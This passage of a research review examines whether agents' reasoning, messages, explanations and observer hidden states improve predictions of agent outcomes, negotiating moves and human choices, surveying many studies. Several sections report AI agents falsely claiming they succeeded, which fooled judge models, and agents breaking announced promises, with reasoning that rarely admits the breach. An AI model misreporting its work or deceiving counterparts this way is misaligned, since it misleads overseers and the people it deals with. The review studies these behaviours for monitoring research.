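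*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) found that past reasoning was similarly redundant for the agent itself. On 80 tasks, the agent's average reward was 0.718 with all past thinking deleted from its context and 0.627 with it kept. The increase could be due to chance, but a large loss would probably have shown up.

The harm under clustering probably comes more from the clustering method than from the reasoning. Gill and colleagues saw a larger drop where no reasoning was involved. For DeepSeek-V3.2 on Tau2-Bench, AUROC fell from 0.955 when they clustered observations alone to 0.866 when they clustered actions and observations jointly. It was 0.952 when they clustered the two separately and interleaved the state numbers. Joint clustering likely lowers the score because it separates turns that match in one respect but differ in another. Two turns with the same refund and the same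 confirmation can end up in different states because the agent reasoned about them in different words. The researchers did not try clustering the reasoning separately, which would be the obvious fix.

### Other explanations for the missing gain

The averaged scores are harder to dismiss, but redundancy is only one possible explanation for them. The alternatives below are this report's analysis, not findings of the paper.

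In the simplest case, reasoning text is redundant because the action already shows what the agent concluded. If the agent reasons that a customer is entitled to a refund and then issues it, the function call shows the conclusion, much as the loan agent's approval could reveal its rule without any stated reason. If so, reasoning text should help prediction most before the corresponding action appears in the log.

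Averaging may also hide the part of the reasoning that matters. Suppose the agent writes, "I haven't verified this customer's identity, but I'll go ahead." The encoder compresses that sentence and perhaps hundreds of others into one vector, which averaging then gives a weight of 5% if the attempt has 20 turns. Actions are averaged the same way, but they are usually short, so the encoder loses less of them. When Gill and colleagues let their main predictor, a small neural network, learn which turns to weight more heavily, its AUROC was 0.901, compared with 0.906 for plain averaging. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because that predictor's input included no reasoning and weighting whole turns can't recover details the encoder has already lost.

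A third possibility is that the reasoning helped a little and the longer vector hurt a little. Adding the reasoning lengthens the description of each turn from 6,144 numbers to 9,216 without providing more attempts to learn from. The classifiers compare whole vectors, and the encoder gives all its embeddings the same overall magnitude, so reasoning makes up roughly a third of the comparison regardless of how useful it is. A control could test this by giving each attempt the reasoning from a different attempt at the same task. If the score then fell well below 0.906, the real reasoning must have been helping enough to offset the harm from the longer vector.

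A baseline of 0.910 also leaves only a little room for improvement. The researchers' neural network reached 0.930 on nearly the same set of tasks without using any reasoning text, after training on attempts by all three models. The simple classifiers missed some information, and adding the reasoning text didn't help them use it.

### Predicting before the outcome is settled

Predicting success early in an attempt would test several of these explanations at once. After three turns, the actions have not yet determined the outcome, so the reasoning might improve even an ideal predictor, and the baseline without reasoning is weaker. Researchers could compare predictors with and without reasoning at every turn. They could also give a predictor the reasoning for the next action before adding the action itself. If the reasoning improved predictions only until the action was added, that would support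 the idea that the action expresses the reasoning.

*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of whether an agent using websites had already made an error that it would leave uncorrected. Another language model identified these errors after reading the whole attempt. With features from the log and from repeated queries to the agent, the average AUROC was 0.690 during the first 40% of an attempt and 0.776 during the last fifth. A predictor that used the model's token probabilities scored 0.720 early and 0.714 late, so the observable features had missed some early information about failure.

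The information that predicts success may be in the model's hidden states more than in the words of its reasoning. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier, on hidden states to predict from the first step whether the reasoning would succeed. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.787 for Qwen2.5-3B, and a classifier that used word frequencies in the text of the first step scored 0.197 lower. Word frequencies are a crude summary of the text, so a better text classifier might narrow the gap. The probe's score also comes from only 89 examples, and the tasks were reasoning problems, not agent tasks.

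AgentClinic, another benchmark in *Divergent Paths*, would suit a second test with the same Qwen model. A doctor agent interviews a simulated patient, orders tests and names a diagnosis. The researchers repeatedly regenerated the last turn of each attempt from the same interview, and for 17% of Qwen's attempts, substantial shares of the diagnoses were right and substantial shares were wrong. *Divergent Paths* estimates that a perfect reader of the interview could reach an AUROC of about 0.95, while its simple classifiers reached 0.849 on a somewhat different set of cases. Reasoning from the middle of an interview might name a suspected disease that the agent's questions only hint at. A fair test would have to omit the reasoning in the last turn because it would reveal the diagnosis.

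### Coding the reasons by content

A researcher can look for particular statements in a trace instead of embedding all of it. Some of Pan and colleagues' features recorded whether the agent wrote that an action had no effect, that it was on the wrong page, or that the website was broken. They also measured the length of its reasoning. To see which features mattered, they removed groups of correlated features one at a time and retrained the predictor. No removal lowered the AUROC by more than 0.005 on average, and the effects varied more than that between models and benchmarks.

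This agrees with the finding of redundancy but is a weaker test of it. Pan and colleagues never removed all the reasoning features together, so the remaining ones may have made up for those removed. Features of the agent's behaviour could also make up for them. For example, an agent that writes that its click did nothing will often click again, and the log records the repetition.

*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) describes a similar overlap in coding agents. In failing attempts, one of them, RepairAgent, often repeated that the last fix had failed and that it needed another, without saying why. Such vague thoughts might well predict failure, but so would the string of failed fixes. To measure what the stated reasons add to the prediction, a study would have to compare attempts with similar records of failure but different stated reasons.

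More text can make a predictor less effective, even if it reads the text directly. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a monitor to spot failing coding agents from the task description and the last eight steps of thoughts, actions and observations. When they added a summary of the whole attempt so far, the monitor caught fewer failures in seven of ten comparisons at matched limits on false alarms. They suspect that the summary was a distraction. The monitor always received thoughts together with actions and observations, so we can't tell from the results what the thoughts contributed.

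### A case where thoughts helped

The reasoning in *Divergent Paths* was the model's native trace, which it learned to write in training. A rationale that a prompt requires for each action is shorter, so a decisive word is less likely to be lost among others, and a developer can specify what it must cover. *Divergent Paths* also describes an agent that chooses each action from a history that omits its earlier reasoning, whereas a ReAct agent usually keeps its thoughts in context.

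*R2E-Gym* (2025) fine-tuned a language model with 14 billion parameters as a verifier, which reads a coding agent's attempt and judges whether the resulting code change is correct. Including the agent's ReAct-style thoughts raised the verifier's accuracy from 68.8% to 71.8%. When the verifier chose the best of 26 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the thoughts raised the share of problems solved from 41.4% to 42.8%, or by about seven problems. This improvement is small, and the comparison has no error bars.

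Thoughts might help here and not on Tau2-Bench for two reasons. The verifier has no labelled attempts at the problem it is judging, whereas Gill and colleagues' classifiers had about 33 and could learn which actions tended to lead to failure on that task. The log also leaves out the tests that decide whether the code is correct, so a thought such as "this still breaks on empty input" could give the verifier information that is hard to work out from the code.

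A general verifier may also be misled by the agent's claims. In one incorrect attempt that *R2E-Gym* examines, the verifier predicted success and gave most of its attention to the agent's claims that it had fixed the issue and handled the edge cases. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) reports the same problem with language models that judge web agents. One agent failed several times to apply a filter and then stated that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim and marked the attempt as a success. A classifier trained on labelled attempts at the task can learn that failed attempts can also end with this claim. A general verifier has to learn from other tasks how far to trust such claims, and its accuracy could drop if a new version of the agent declared success more readily.

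## Messages and hidden states as features for predicting a negotiating agent

A company can log the reasoning of agents it runs, but someone negotiating with another company's agent sees only its offers and messages. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tests how well a predictor can anticipate such an agent's next move. The predictor never sees the agent's private reasoning, so the study is relevant to what an agent's messages add to its record of moves. A message may give reasons for an offer, but the agent writes those reasons to influence the other side.

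### Two games and two groups of agents

In the bargaining game, two agents divide a sum of money. One proposes a split and sends a message with it, and the other accepts or rejects. After a rejection they swap roles, and the money usually becomes worth less to them with each round. If an agent's discount factor is 0.9, a share of $5,000 agreed in round 3 is worth 5,000 × 0.9² = $4,050 to it. In the negotiation game, a seller and a buyer haggle over the price of one item, and each has a valuation that the other may or may not know.

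The researchers predicted whether an agent would accept the current offer, scored by AUROC, and what it would offer next, scored by R². An R² of 1 is a perfect forecast, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that.

The training data came from a tournament among 13 frontier models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all playing with the same prompt. The test agents came from a December 2025 hackathon in which 34 student teams competed for a cash prize. The teams produced 91 agents, counting revised versions separately. All ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite, but the teams wrote different prompts, control code and fallback rules. A predictor that learned only how one model's style differs from another's would therefore do badly on the test.

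For each test agent, the predictor received up to 16 of that agent's complete earlier games. The predictor was TabPFN, a model that reads a table of labelled rows and fills in the labels of new rows without further training. Its table held up to 3,000 decisions by the 13 tournament models plus all the decisions from the test agent's earlier games. Each row described one decision with four blocks of features:

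- **Game state:** the round, the current offer, any public discount factors or valuations, and the offers and responses of the last five rounds.
- **Dialogue embedding:** the messages of the current round, which a sentence encoder turned into 384 numbers and the researchers compressed to five.
- **Observer:** the hidden state of a small language model with one to three billion parameters. It read the public state and the dialogue, in a prompt that stopped just where an "accept" or "reject" would come next. The researchers discarded its answer and kept the numbers from its middle-to-late layers.
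- **Agent marker:** a label for the agent that made the decision, so that TabPFN could tell the test agent's habits from everyone else's.

### What each block added

With 16 earlier games and Gemma-2-2B as the Observer, the AUROCs for predicting acceptance were:

| Input to the predictor | Bargaining | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| All four blocks | 0.831 | 0.826 |
| Without the dialogue embedding | 0.833 | 0.815 |
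| Without the Observer's hidden state | 0.791 | 0.803 |
| Without the game state | 0.778 | 0.615 |
| Game state and agent marker only | 0.796 | 0.779 |
| Dialogue embedding and agent marker only | 0.583 | 0.621 |

Removing the hidden state lowered the AUROC by 0.040 in bargaining and 0.023 in negotiation. Removing the dialogue embedding made no real difference in bargaining and lowered the AUROC by 0.011 in negotiation, about one standard error. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the hidden state makes the embedding largely redundant. In bargaining, however, the embedding did not help even without the hidden state, since adding it to the game state and agent marker changed the AUROC from 0.796 to 0.791.

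The gain from the hidden state may not come only from the agent's words, because the Observer also received the game state. Its hidden state might encode that an offer is poor for this stage of the game, a judgement that combines several columns of the table. The Observer's input also included messages from earlier rounds, whereas the dialogue embedding covered only the current one. The ablation removes whole blocks, so it can't separate these contributions. Running the Observer without the messages would show how much of the gain depends on them.

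The gain in negotiation also depends on the baseline. In a separate comparison, whose listed inputs don't include the agent marker, the game state alone reached an AUROC of 0.827, as high as all four blocks together in the table above, so the marker seems to have hurt the negotiation predictor. Against this stronger baseline, Gemma's hidden state raised the AUROC by only 0.011, though the hidden state of Qwen3-1.7B, another Observer, raised it by 0.036. The bargaining gain held up better, with Gemma's hidden state raising the AUROC from 0.756 to 0.793.

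Forecasts of the next offer were similarly mixed. In bargaining, adding the hidden state raised the median R² from 0.622 to 0.676 and cut the typical error on a $10,000 split from $552 to $473. In negotiation, the predictor without it already reached 0.857, and none of the three Observers clearly improved on that, apparently because an agent's past prices left little variation for other features to explain.

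### The small model's hidden state and its answer

A simpler approach is to show a large language model the same earlier games and ask what the agent will do. Shapira and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the model family the students had used. With 16 games, its AUROC was about 0.06 below that of the best Observer version in bargaining and 0.07 below in negotiation. Its forecasts of the next bargaining offer were worse than guessing the average.

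Hidden states account for only part of this deficit. Even without the Observer, TabPFN beat the large model by about 0.02 in both games, and it had thousands of other agents' decisions to learn from. The large model also answered without writing any thinking text. In a pilot on five agents per game, allowing 2,000 tokens of thinking raised its AUROC from 0.733 to 0.806 in bargaining but lowered it from 0.720 to 0.642 in negotiation. The Observer version scored 0.881 and 0.750 on the same cases.

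A cleaner comparison takes both features from the same small model, Gemma-2-2B. The researchers gave TabPFN the probability that the model assigned to "accept" in place of its hidden state. On its own, this probability scored 0.585 in bargaining and 0.464 in negotiation, while the hidden state scored 0.701 and 0.536. Adding the probability to the game state raised the bargaining score from 0.756 to 0.767, while adding the hidden state raised it to 0.793. Using both was no better than using the hidden state alone.

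The likely reason is that the answer is a single number, which fixes in advance how the facts about the game count towards acceptance. The hidden state keeps more of those facts separate, and TabPFN can learn from labelled decisions which of them matter for this population of agents. The results from three Observers fit this explanation. Their direct answers in negotiation scored between 0.403, which is worse than guessing, and 0.717, but when any of their hidden states was added to the game state, the scores were between 0.837 and 0.863.

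### The same text in different forms

The hidden state of a small model that reads the public record can contain only information from that record and from the model's training. Because the hidden state is a fixed function of what the model read, an ideal predictor with the same text would gain nothing from it, just as it would gain nothing from a rationale. TabPFN gains because it isn't an ideal predictor and because its rows contain less information than the text the Observer read. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the hidden state makes the information more usable.

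In *On the Role of Language Representations in Auto-Bidding*, Zhu, Luan and colleagues (2026) predicted the bids of an automated online advertiser from numerical features such as its remaining budget. They also described the advertiser's situation in words ("Budget: 80%", "Time remaining: 2 hours") and embedded the description with a language model. The numbers alone gave an R² of 0.880 and the text alone 0.121. Joining the embedding to the numbers lowered R² to 0.850, while cross-attention, which lets the predictor learn how much of the text to use in each case, raised it to 0.886. That gain is tiny and comes from the best of five methods, but the loss of 0.030 shows that adding informative text can make a predictor worse. Gill and colleagues saw something similar when they added reasoning embeddings to a coding of an agent's actions.

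The choice of encoder matters as well as the method of joining. A general-purpose sentence encoder places texts close together when they are about the same thing, as "I could go to 4,000" and "I could never go to 4,000" are. The difference between them may well disappear when the embedding is reduced from 384 numbers to five. One remedy is to adjust the encoder to the outcome before extracting the embeddings. *MulTaBench* (2026), a benchmark for prediction from tables that include text or images, tested this. Across 56 existing datasets with text, the adjusted embeddings beat the general ones on average for every type of predictor tried. On the benchmark's own datasets, a small adjusted encoder beat an unadjusted one about ten times larger, but the researchers had selected those datasets because adjustment helped.

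Shapira and colleagues did not adjust either of their encoders. They instead prompted the Observer so that its hidden state represented the situation at the point of deciding whether to accept. The poor performance of their dialogue embedding is therefore weak evidence that the messages contained nothing useful. Some of the training games also had no messages, so TabPFN had fewer examples from which to learn what a message implies.

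The hidden state in this study comes from Gemma, which read the negotiation but never ran inside the students' agents. If an agent's code accepts any offer above $4,000 and none of its moves or messages has revealed this, TabPFN can't recover the threshold from Gemma's hidden state. Probes on the hidden states of the model making the decisions could in principle find such a plan, but a counterpart in a negotiation wouldn't grant the access they require.

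### When people announce what they will do

A message that names the coming decision would seem to be the most useful to a predictor. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models use such messages when the person sending them has a motive to mislead. In the paper's data, 42 students at a Chinese university each played a six-round game with five GPT-4o agents. In every round, the student could talk with the agent before both chose to cooperate or defect. Each player earned 2 points if both cooperated and none if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 points and the cooperator none. A student could therefore gain by promising to cooperate, persuading the agent to do so, and then defecting.

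Eight open-weight language models, with reasoning switched off, predicted the students' choices. They reached an AUROC of 0.80 from the record of earlier decisions, 0.70 from the dialogue alone, and 0.79 from both together. The announcements were informative on their own, since the paper's figures imply that students cooperated in about 72% of rounds in which they had announced cooperation and about 52% of the others. But most of that information was already in the record of earlier decisions.

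The researchers then looked only at the 646 rounds in which a student had announced a decision. Adding the current round's dialogue to the decisions so far in that game changed accuracy as follows:

| Rounds with an announcement | Number | Decisions only | With the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student kept to it | 470 | 76% | 95% |
| Student broke it | 176 | 65% | 17% |
| All | 646 | 73% | 74% |

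Predicting that students would always do what they announced would have been right in 470 of the 646 rounds, or 73%. The models with the dialogue came close to doing this. Adding the dialogue barely changed their overall accuracy because students kept most of their announcements. If more students had broken them, the models would have done much worse with the dialogue than without it.

The models could not know in advance which announcements students would keep, so a fairer test of their judgement uses only information available beforehand. In 53 rounds, a student announced a choice that they had not yet made in that game. The models gave an average probability of 0.13 that the student would follow through when they saw only the decisions, and 0.69 when they saw the dialogue. Students followed through in 40% of these rounds, so the models' estimates were too low without the dialogue, and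 with it they gave the announcements too much weight. The 40% has a wide margin of error because the rounds came from only 20 students.

Zhang and colleagues also took rounds in which the student had not announced a decision and added one sentence announcing one. Before the addition, predictions matched the student's real choice 75% of the time. This rose to 98% when the added sentence announced that choice and fell to 8% when it announced the other one.

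The most effective correction was a short list of what the student had announced in each earlier round and what they had then done. With this list in the prompt, the average probability for the 53 surprising announcements fell from 0.69 to 0.40, which was the true rate. Giving the models the full earlier dialogue lowered it only to 0.60. The dialogue and the record of decisions together contained the same facts, but the list put each announcement next to the decision that followed it.

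### What an announced intention is worth

These results come from students in low-stakes games, and the models had no training on similar players. A predictor like TabPFN could learn from labelled examples how well announcements predict actions, even if the announcements are dishonest. If an agent did the opposite of its announcement 95% of the time, a predictor with examples from earlier games could reverse each announcement and be right 95% of the time. An announcement doesn't help when the agent makes the same one whatever it is about to do, or when its past moves are already enough to predict the next one.

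In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language model agents plan privately, announce an action and then act, over ten rounds of several games. In one game, the players split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal. GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their announcements in this game, but their next order was easy to predict because they chose the expensive meal every round. The same model broke only 15.3% of its announcements in a game that rewards coordination, so an agent's record of keeping promises in one setting is weak evidence of whether it will keep them in another.

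Agents that take announcements at face value can also score poorly. Llama-4-Maverick tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced that they would. When one Llama-4-Maverick agent played with four Claude Opus 4.6 agents, it averaged 0.02 points a round, while they averaged 2.62.

In the games where deception was most common, agents' private plans predicted their actions better than their announcements did. Agents had already planned to break over 90% of the announcements they broke in those games. However, the experimenters showed each agent its plan again before it acted, so the plan may have helped to produce the action it predicted. When GPT-5.2 agents had to decide who would bear a cost for the whole group, they had planned to break only 4.5% of the announcements they broke.

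Reasoning written at the moment of action may not mention a broken promise either. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned public promises to nine models, which broke them in 56.6% of scenarios. Another language model graded the accompanying reasoning and found that, for most of the models, it usually didn't acknowledge the broken promise. Because the researchers had written the promises, the models may have been less likely to keep them than promises of their own. Even so, a monitor that searched the reasoning for admissions would have missed most of the breaches, while one that compared each promise with the action would have caught them all.

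## Explanations as features for predicting labels and human choices

A language model's explanation can also be a feature for predicting something the model does not influence, such as the topic of a scientific paper or whether a customer will buy a product. The independence argument in the first section implies that any gain over a predictor with the same input must come from the model's background knowledge or from the explanation making that input easier to use. The explanation also tends to reveal the model's answer, so a study has to show that the reasons improve the prediction beyond what the answer alone adds.

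### TAPE and its three sets of features

*Harnessing Explanations* (He, Bresson and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version of the method, called TAPE. Its main dataset is a citation network of 169,343 computer science papers. The task is to assign each paper to a subject category, given its title and abstract, the citations between papers, and the categories of some of the other papers.

The researchers gave GPT-3.5 each paper's title and abstract and asked it to rank five likely categories, then explain its reasoning. They fine-tuned two copies of DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, to predict the category, one from the title and abstract and the other from GPT-3.5's explanation. The two copies' embeddings served as two sets of features, and the ranked list of categories served as a third. The researchers trained a separate graph neural network on each set, combining each paper's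 features with those of papers linked to it by citations, and averaged the three networks' predictions.

An explanation can help by stating a connection that the original text leaves out or only implies. In one example, the task was to identify which type of diabetes a medical paper studied. GPT-3.5's explanation linked two strains of mice in the study to type 2 diabetes, a connection the paper didn't state explicitly. A network that used the explanation got the answer right, while one that used the paper's own text got it wrong.

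On the computer science papers, accuracy in per cent for three designs of graph network was:

| Graph network | Title and abstract | Explanation | Ranked categories | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 74.98 | 74.60 | 74.00 | 75.20 |
| GraphSAGE | 74.20 | 75.35 | 75.24 | 76.72 |
| RevGAT | 75.04 | 75.29 | 75.19 | 77.50 |

With GraphSAGE and RevGAT, a list of five categories did about as well as the explanation that came with it. Using all three sets of features raised RevGAT's accuracy by about 2.5 points over the title and abstract alone, but the ablation has no column for the title, abstract and ranked list without the explanation. The list might account for most of the gain. Averaging the networks' predictions might also account for some of it, because several networks with different errors usually do better together than any one alone. Averaging three networks trained on the title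 and abstract from different random starts would have measured that effect.

GPT-3.5 may have seen some of these papers and their categories in training. To check, He et al. collected 46,198 papers published in 2023, after the model's training data ended. GPT-3.5 alone classified 73.6% of them correctly, about the same as for the older papers, and TAPE with RevGAT reached 84.2%. Memorised categories therefore don't explain TAPE's success, but this test also doesn't show how much the explanations contribute apart from GPT-3.5's answers.

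He and colleagues also prove that explanations can help under two conditions. Let Z be the small model's embedding of the paper, Z_L the large model's internal representation of it, E the explanation and y the category. H(a | b) is the average uncertainty about a that remains once b is known. The conditions are

- fidelity: H(Z_L | E) = ε
- non-redundancy: H(y | Z, Z_L) = H(y | Z) − ε′, with ε′ > ε

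The first says that the explanation leaves only a little uncertainty, ε, about the large model's representation. The second says that this representation would remove a larger amount, ε′, of the small model's uncertainty about the category. It follows that

H(y | Z, E) ≤ H(y | Z, Z_L) + H(Z_L | E) = H(y | Z) − ε′ + ε < H(y | Z)

The proof is sound, but its fidelity condition is very demanding. One of the paper's datasets has seven possible topics, so ε′ can't exceed log₂ 7, about 2.8 bits. The explanation would have to leave less than 2.8 bits of uncertainty about the large model's entire representation, which a short paragraph almost certainly can't do. Explanations can help without meeting this condition, so the theorem doesn't explain why TAPE works.

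### Named features from judgements and reasons

Embeddings are hard for people to interpret because a single number in one has no obvious meaning. In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, Barlier and Skrlj (2026) had language models create named features instead. GPT-5.4 proposed about 90 features at a time, each with a description and a short list of allowed values. One feature for crowdfunding projects was how specific the main noun in the title is. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-nano, read every text and chose a value for each feature. The researchers then kept the features that most improved a standard predictor, up to a limit of ten. They showed GPT-5.4 some pairs that the predictor still ranked wrongly and asked for more features.

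They tested whether a Kickstarter project would succeed (from its name), whether readers would find a book review on Amazon helpful, and whether a Stack Overflow question was of high quality. The baseline had ordinary columns such as the funding goal or star rating. The AUROCs were:

| Input to the predictor | Kickstarter | Amazon | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary columns only | 0.744 | 0.761 | 0.854 |
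| With word frequencies | 0.753 | 0.825 | 0.947 |
| With sentence embeddings | 0.757 | 0.820 | 0.951 |
| With ten named features | 0.764 | 0.837 | 0.932 |
| With named features and embeddings | 0.768 | 0.848 | 0.961 |
| With all three | 0.769 | 0.851 | 0.970 |

The named features predicted better than embeddings on two of the three datasets, and adding them to the embeddings improved predictions on all three. However, the embeddings came from a small general-purpose encoder, and Barlier and Skrlj compressed them to 50 numbers without adjusting them to the task. The named features had an advantage because they were repeatedly selected for predicting the outcome. Barlier and Skrlj also don't describe using separate data to choose ten features from more than a thousand candidates, so the reported scores may be somewhat too high.

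GPT-4.1-nano gave no reasons for its choices, so these gains show what a model's judgements can add without rationales. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) used rationales to find which judgements to ask for. A language model compared two texts at a time and wrote how they differed and which was stronger in each respect. A second model call grouped these remarks into shared features.

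A statistical model then estimated how strongly each text shows each feature. If Δ is the difference between two texts on a feature, the model assumes that

- P(the rationale mentions the feature) = σ(log(2 cosh Δ) + γ)
- P(it names the first text as stronger, if it mentions the feature) = σ(Δ + β)

σ turns any number into a probability, γ is how readily the language model mentions that feature, and β is its bias towards the text it read first. With γ = −2, the chance of a mention is about 21% when the texts are equal and 50% when Δ is 2. So when the model doesn't mention the feature, that is weak evidence that the two texts are similar.

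Arnaudo and colleagues applied the method to ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes their mind. The task was to pick which of two replies had succeeded. From comparisons among 300 exchanges, they found 29 features, including concrete illustrations and a confrontational tone. A smaller GPT model then scored every exchange on each feature from 0 to 10, and they fit a regression to weight the scores.

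These features identified the successful reply in 62.6% of 800 new pairs, compared with 61.6% for embeddings and 63.8% for more than 3,000 hand-designed features from earlier research. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the readable features appear to have done about as well as embeddings here. Reply length alone reached 59.3%. Features that GPT-5.4 proposed from a description of the task, without seeing any exchanges, reached 61.3%, so the rationales added little accuracy over the model's general ideas about persuasion.

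### Rationales that restate the answer

When the researchers asked the language model directly which reply had succeeded, it was right only 56.9% of the time, so the features must have contained more than the model's own answer. Most studies can't so easily rule out that the predictor relies only on the model's answer. If an explanation ends "so this is a paper about computer vision", a predictor can do well by recovering that conclusion and ignoring the reasons before it. This is a form of label leakage, though He and colleagues use that term for a separate problem, the presence of correct answers in a model's training data.

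Deleting the conclusion from a rationale is unlikely to stop a classifier from recovering it. In *READER*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model of the same name to detect AI-generated text. It writes a few sentences of evidence and then its verdict, "human" or "AI", which was right for 95.3% of the passages in the test set. The researchers then used BERT, an older language model, to turn the rationales into embeddings, and trained a simple classifier to recover READER's verdict from them. The classifier succeeded 99.97% of the time, and 99.82% of the time when they first removed the words "AI" and "human" from the rationales.

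Su and colleagues correctly present this as evidence that the rationales agree with the verdicts. It also means that a predictor can nearly always infer the verdict from a rationale, even with the label words masked. A classifier that used these rationales to predict who really wrote each passage could therefore be right about 95% of the time just by recovering READER's verdict, even if the evidence in the rationales was worthless.

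One of the paper's examples, a short story written by a person about a man's holiday in Florida, suggests why masking fails. READER classified the story as human-written and cited its very simple sentences as a sign of casual human writing, while GPT-5.2 classified it as AI-generated and cited the same simplicity as a sign of a template. Each rationale describes the sentences in words that favour its own verdict.

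The rationales may still contain a little information about READER's mistakes. With the label words masked, the classifier recovered 99.87% of READER's correct verdicts and 97.80% of its wrong ones, so the rationales for wrong verdicts were slightly more ambiguous. A predictor might use that ambiguity to identify verdicts that are more likely to be wrong.

### Controls for leakage

The most direct control is to give the baseline the model's verdict as well. Writing D for the verdict and using the earlier notation for the smallest average surprise that a family of predictors can reach, the added information of the rationale becomes

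H_V(Y | X, D) − H_V(Y | X, D, R)

Suppose a predictor that sees only loan application forms correctly forecasts repayment for 700 of 1,000 borrowers, and a language model's verdicts are right for 800. If adding the model's rationales to the forms also produces 800 correct forecasts, that is a gain of ten percentage points over the forms alone but no gain over a baseline that already includes the verdicts. Now suppose the rationales contain hedged language in 60 of the 200 cases where the verdict is wrong and in 40 of the 800 where it is right. A predictor that reverses the verdict in each of those cases gets 800 + 60 − 40 = 820 right, and the extra 20 come from the rationales.

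The baseline should receive the verdict in as much detail as the model can give, such as a ranked list or a probability. Otherwise, a rationale could improve the prediction just because a word like "probably" conveys the model's confidence, which the researchers could have asked for directly. In TAPE, the right comparison would be between predictions from the title, abstract and ranked list and predictions that also use the explanation.

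Another control is to swap rationales between cases with the same verdict, similar to the swap suggested earlier for Tau2-Bench. If the predictor does just as well after the swap, the details of the rationales weren't helping. Researchers could also ask the model to describe the evidence without reaching a verdict, as Arnaudo and colleagues did when they asked how replies differed instead of which one had persuaded someone.

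A verdict is a good feature if the aim is only to predict more accurately. But a developer who finds that the verdict accounts for all of the gain can ask for it alone, without generating and embedding an explanation.

### Reasons from the people who choose

The independence argument doesn't apply to people's reasons for their own choices, because those reasons can contain information that no predictor could work out from a person's records. For example, a customer's dislike of greasy lotion affects both her choice and her stated reason, but it may appear nowhere in her age, income or purchase history.

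Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, tested how much such reasons add. They showed 94 women in India three proposals for a sunscreen: an Ayurvedic one, a more expensive one from a dermatologist, and a Korean one that cost the most. For each proposal, the women rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy it. They also rated how believable it was and how different it seemed from other products, then wrote their reasons.

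The researchers used a language model to code each written answer on seven kinds of reason, including price, trust in the evidence, safety and how the product would feel in daily use. A reason received +1 if it favoured buying, −1 if it counted against it and 0 if the respondent didn't give it. A larger model recoded the rows where errors seemed most likely. The researchers gave neither model the ratings and told both to ignore product details that the respondent hadn't used as a reason, such as a high price she didn't mention.

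Some written answers restate the purchase rating, such as "I would definitely buy this", so Pandey and Jajoo excluded stated intentions to buy and general liking from the main analysis. They then predicted the purchase rating for respondents outside the predictor's training data. Background includes each woman's demographics, personality answers and sunscreen habits. The last column gives the AUROC for distinguishing ratings of 4 or 5 from lower ones.

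| Input to the predictor | Average error in the rating | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Background and product | 0.863 | 0.628 |
| With coded reasons | 0.625 | 0.882 |
| Background, product, believability and difference | 0.717 | 0.762 |
| With coded reasons | 0.564 | 0.902 |

These gains are larger than chance would explain. The 95% confidence interval is 0.172 to 0.299 for the first reduction in error and 0.099 to 0.209 for the second. The second comparison is more informative because its baseline already includes some of the respondent's opinions of the product. Restoring the excluded reasons to that model lowered the error further, to 0.535.

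Even so, leakage probably accounts for part of the improvement. The women wrote their reasons after choosing a rating, so someone who had just given a 5 would tend to list points in the product's favour. The coding preserves this tilt, because +1 means the reason supports buying. Excluding "I would buy it" while keeping the signs resembles masking "AI" and "human" in READER's rationales. Recording only which subjects each woman mentioned, without the signs, would show how much of the improvement came from whether her reasons were for or against buying.

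For the same reason, the study doesn't show that reasons help to forecast a choice in advance. By the time a company has these written answers, it also has the ratings. A better test is whether the reasons help to predict a later outcome, such as the favourite each woman chose after seeing all three products. The coded reasons raised the AUROC for predicting that choice from 0.602 to 0.726, or from 0.703 to 0.762 when the predictor also had the believability and difference ratings. But neither baseline included her purchase rating, which was her own verdict on each product. Adding it would show whether her reasons still improve the prediction when that rating is known.

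### Reasons from simulated customers

Companies and researchers increasingly use language models to imitate survey respondents. Pandey and Jajoo gave a model only a real woman's background and a product description, and tested whether it could supply the same reasons she had. On 30 difficult cases, the model found 62.5% of the reasons respondents had given, but only 21% of the reasons it listed matched theirs, and it never produced exactly the right set.

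The researchers then put the simulated reasons into the predictor they had trained on real ones. Its average error was 1.278 points with the real reasons and 2.276 with the simulated ones. The error with simulated reasons was higher than with no reasons (1.760) or with real reasons shuffled between respondents (1.853).

The model often repeated the product's selling points as reasons to buy it. For example, one woman doubted that plant-based ingredients would protect her skin, but a simulated respondent might find them attractive because the product description presented them that way. Such an answer can seem plausible to a reader even when it is the opposite of the real customer's reason.

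The result applies to one way of using simulated reasons, on cases chosen for their difficulty. A predictor trained on simulated reasons could learn to discount the selling points that the model always repeats. But its information would still come from the background and product description, so simulated reasons can't replace asking customers what they think.

### From a useful reason to an explanation of a choice

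Wang argues that even if a model's reasons improved predictions of human choices over a baseline that included the model's verdict, this would not show that the model had explained the choices. Wang distinguishes three achievements, each of which needs its own evidence. Accuracy on new cases is evidence that a model predicts decisions. Readers' judgements that its reasons are coherent and plausible are evidence that it can write rationales. To explain a decision, the model's account must identify something that produced or shaped that decision.

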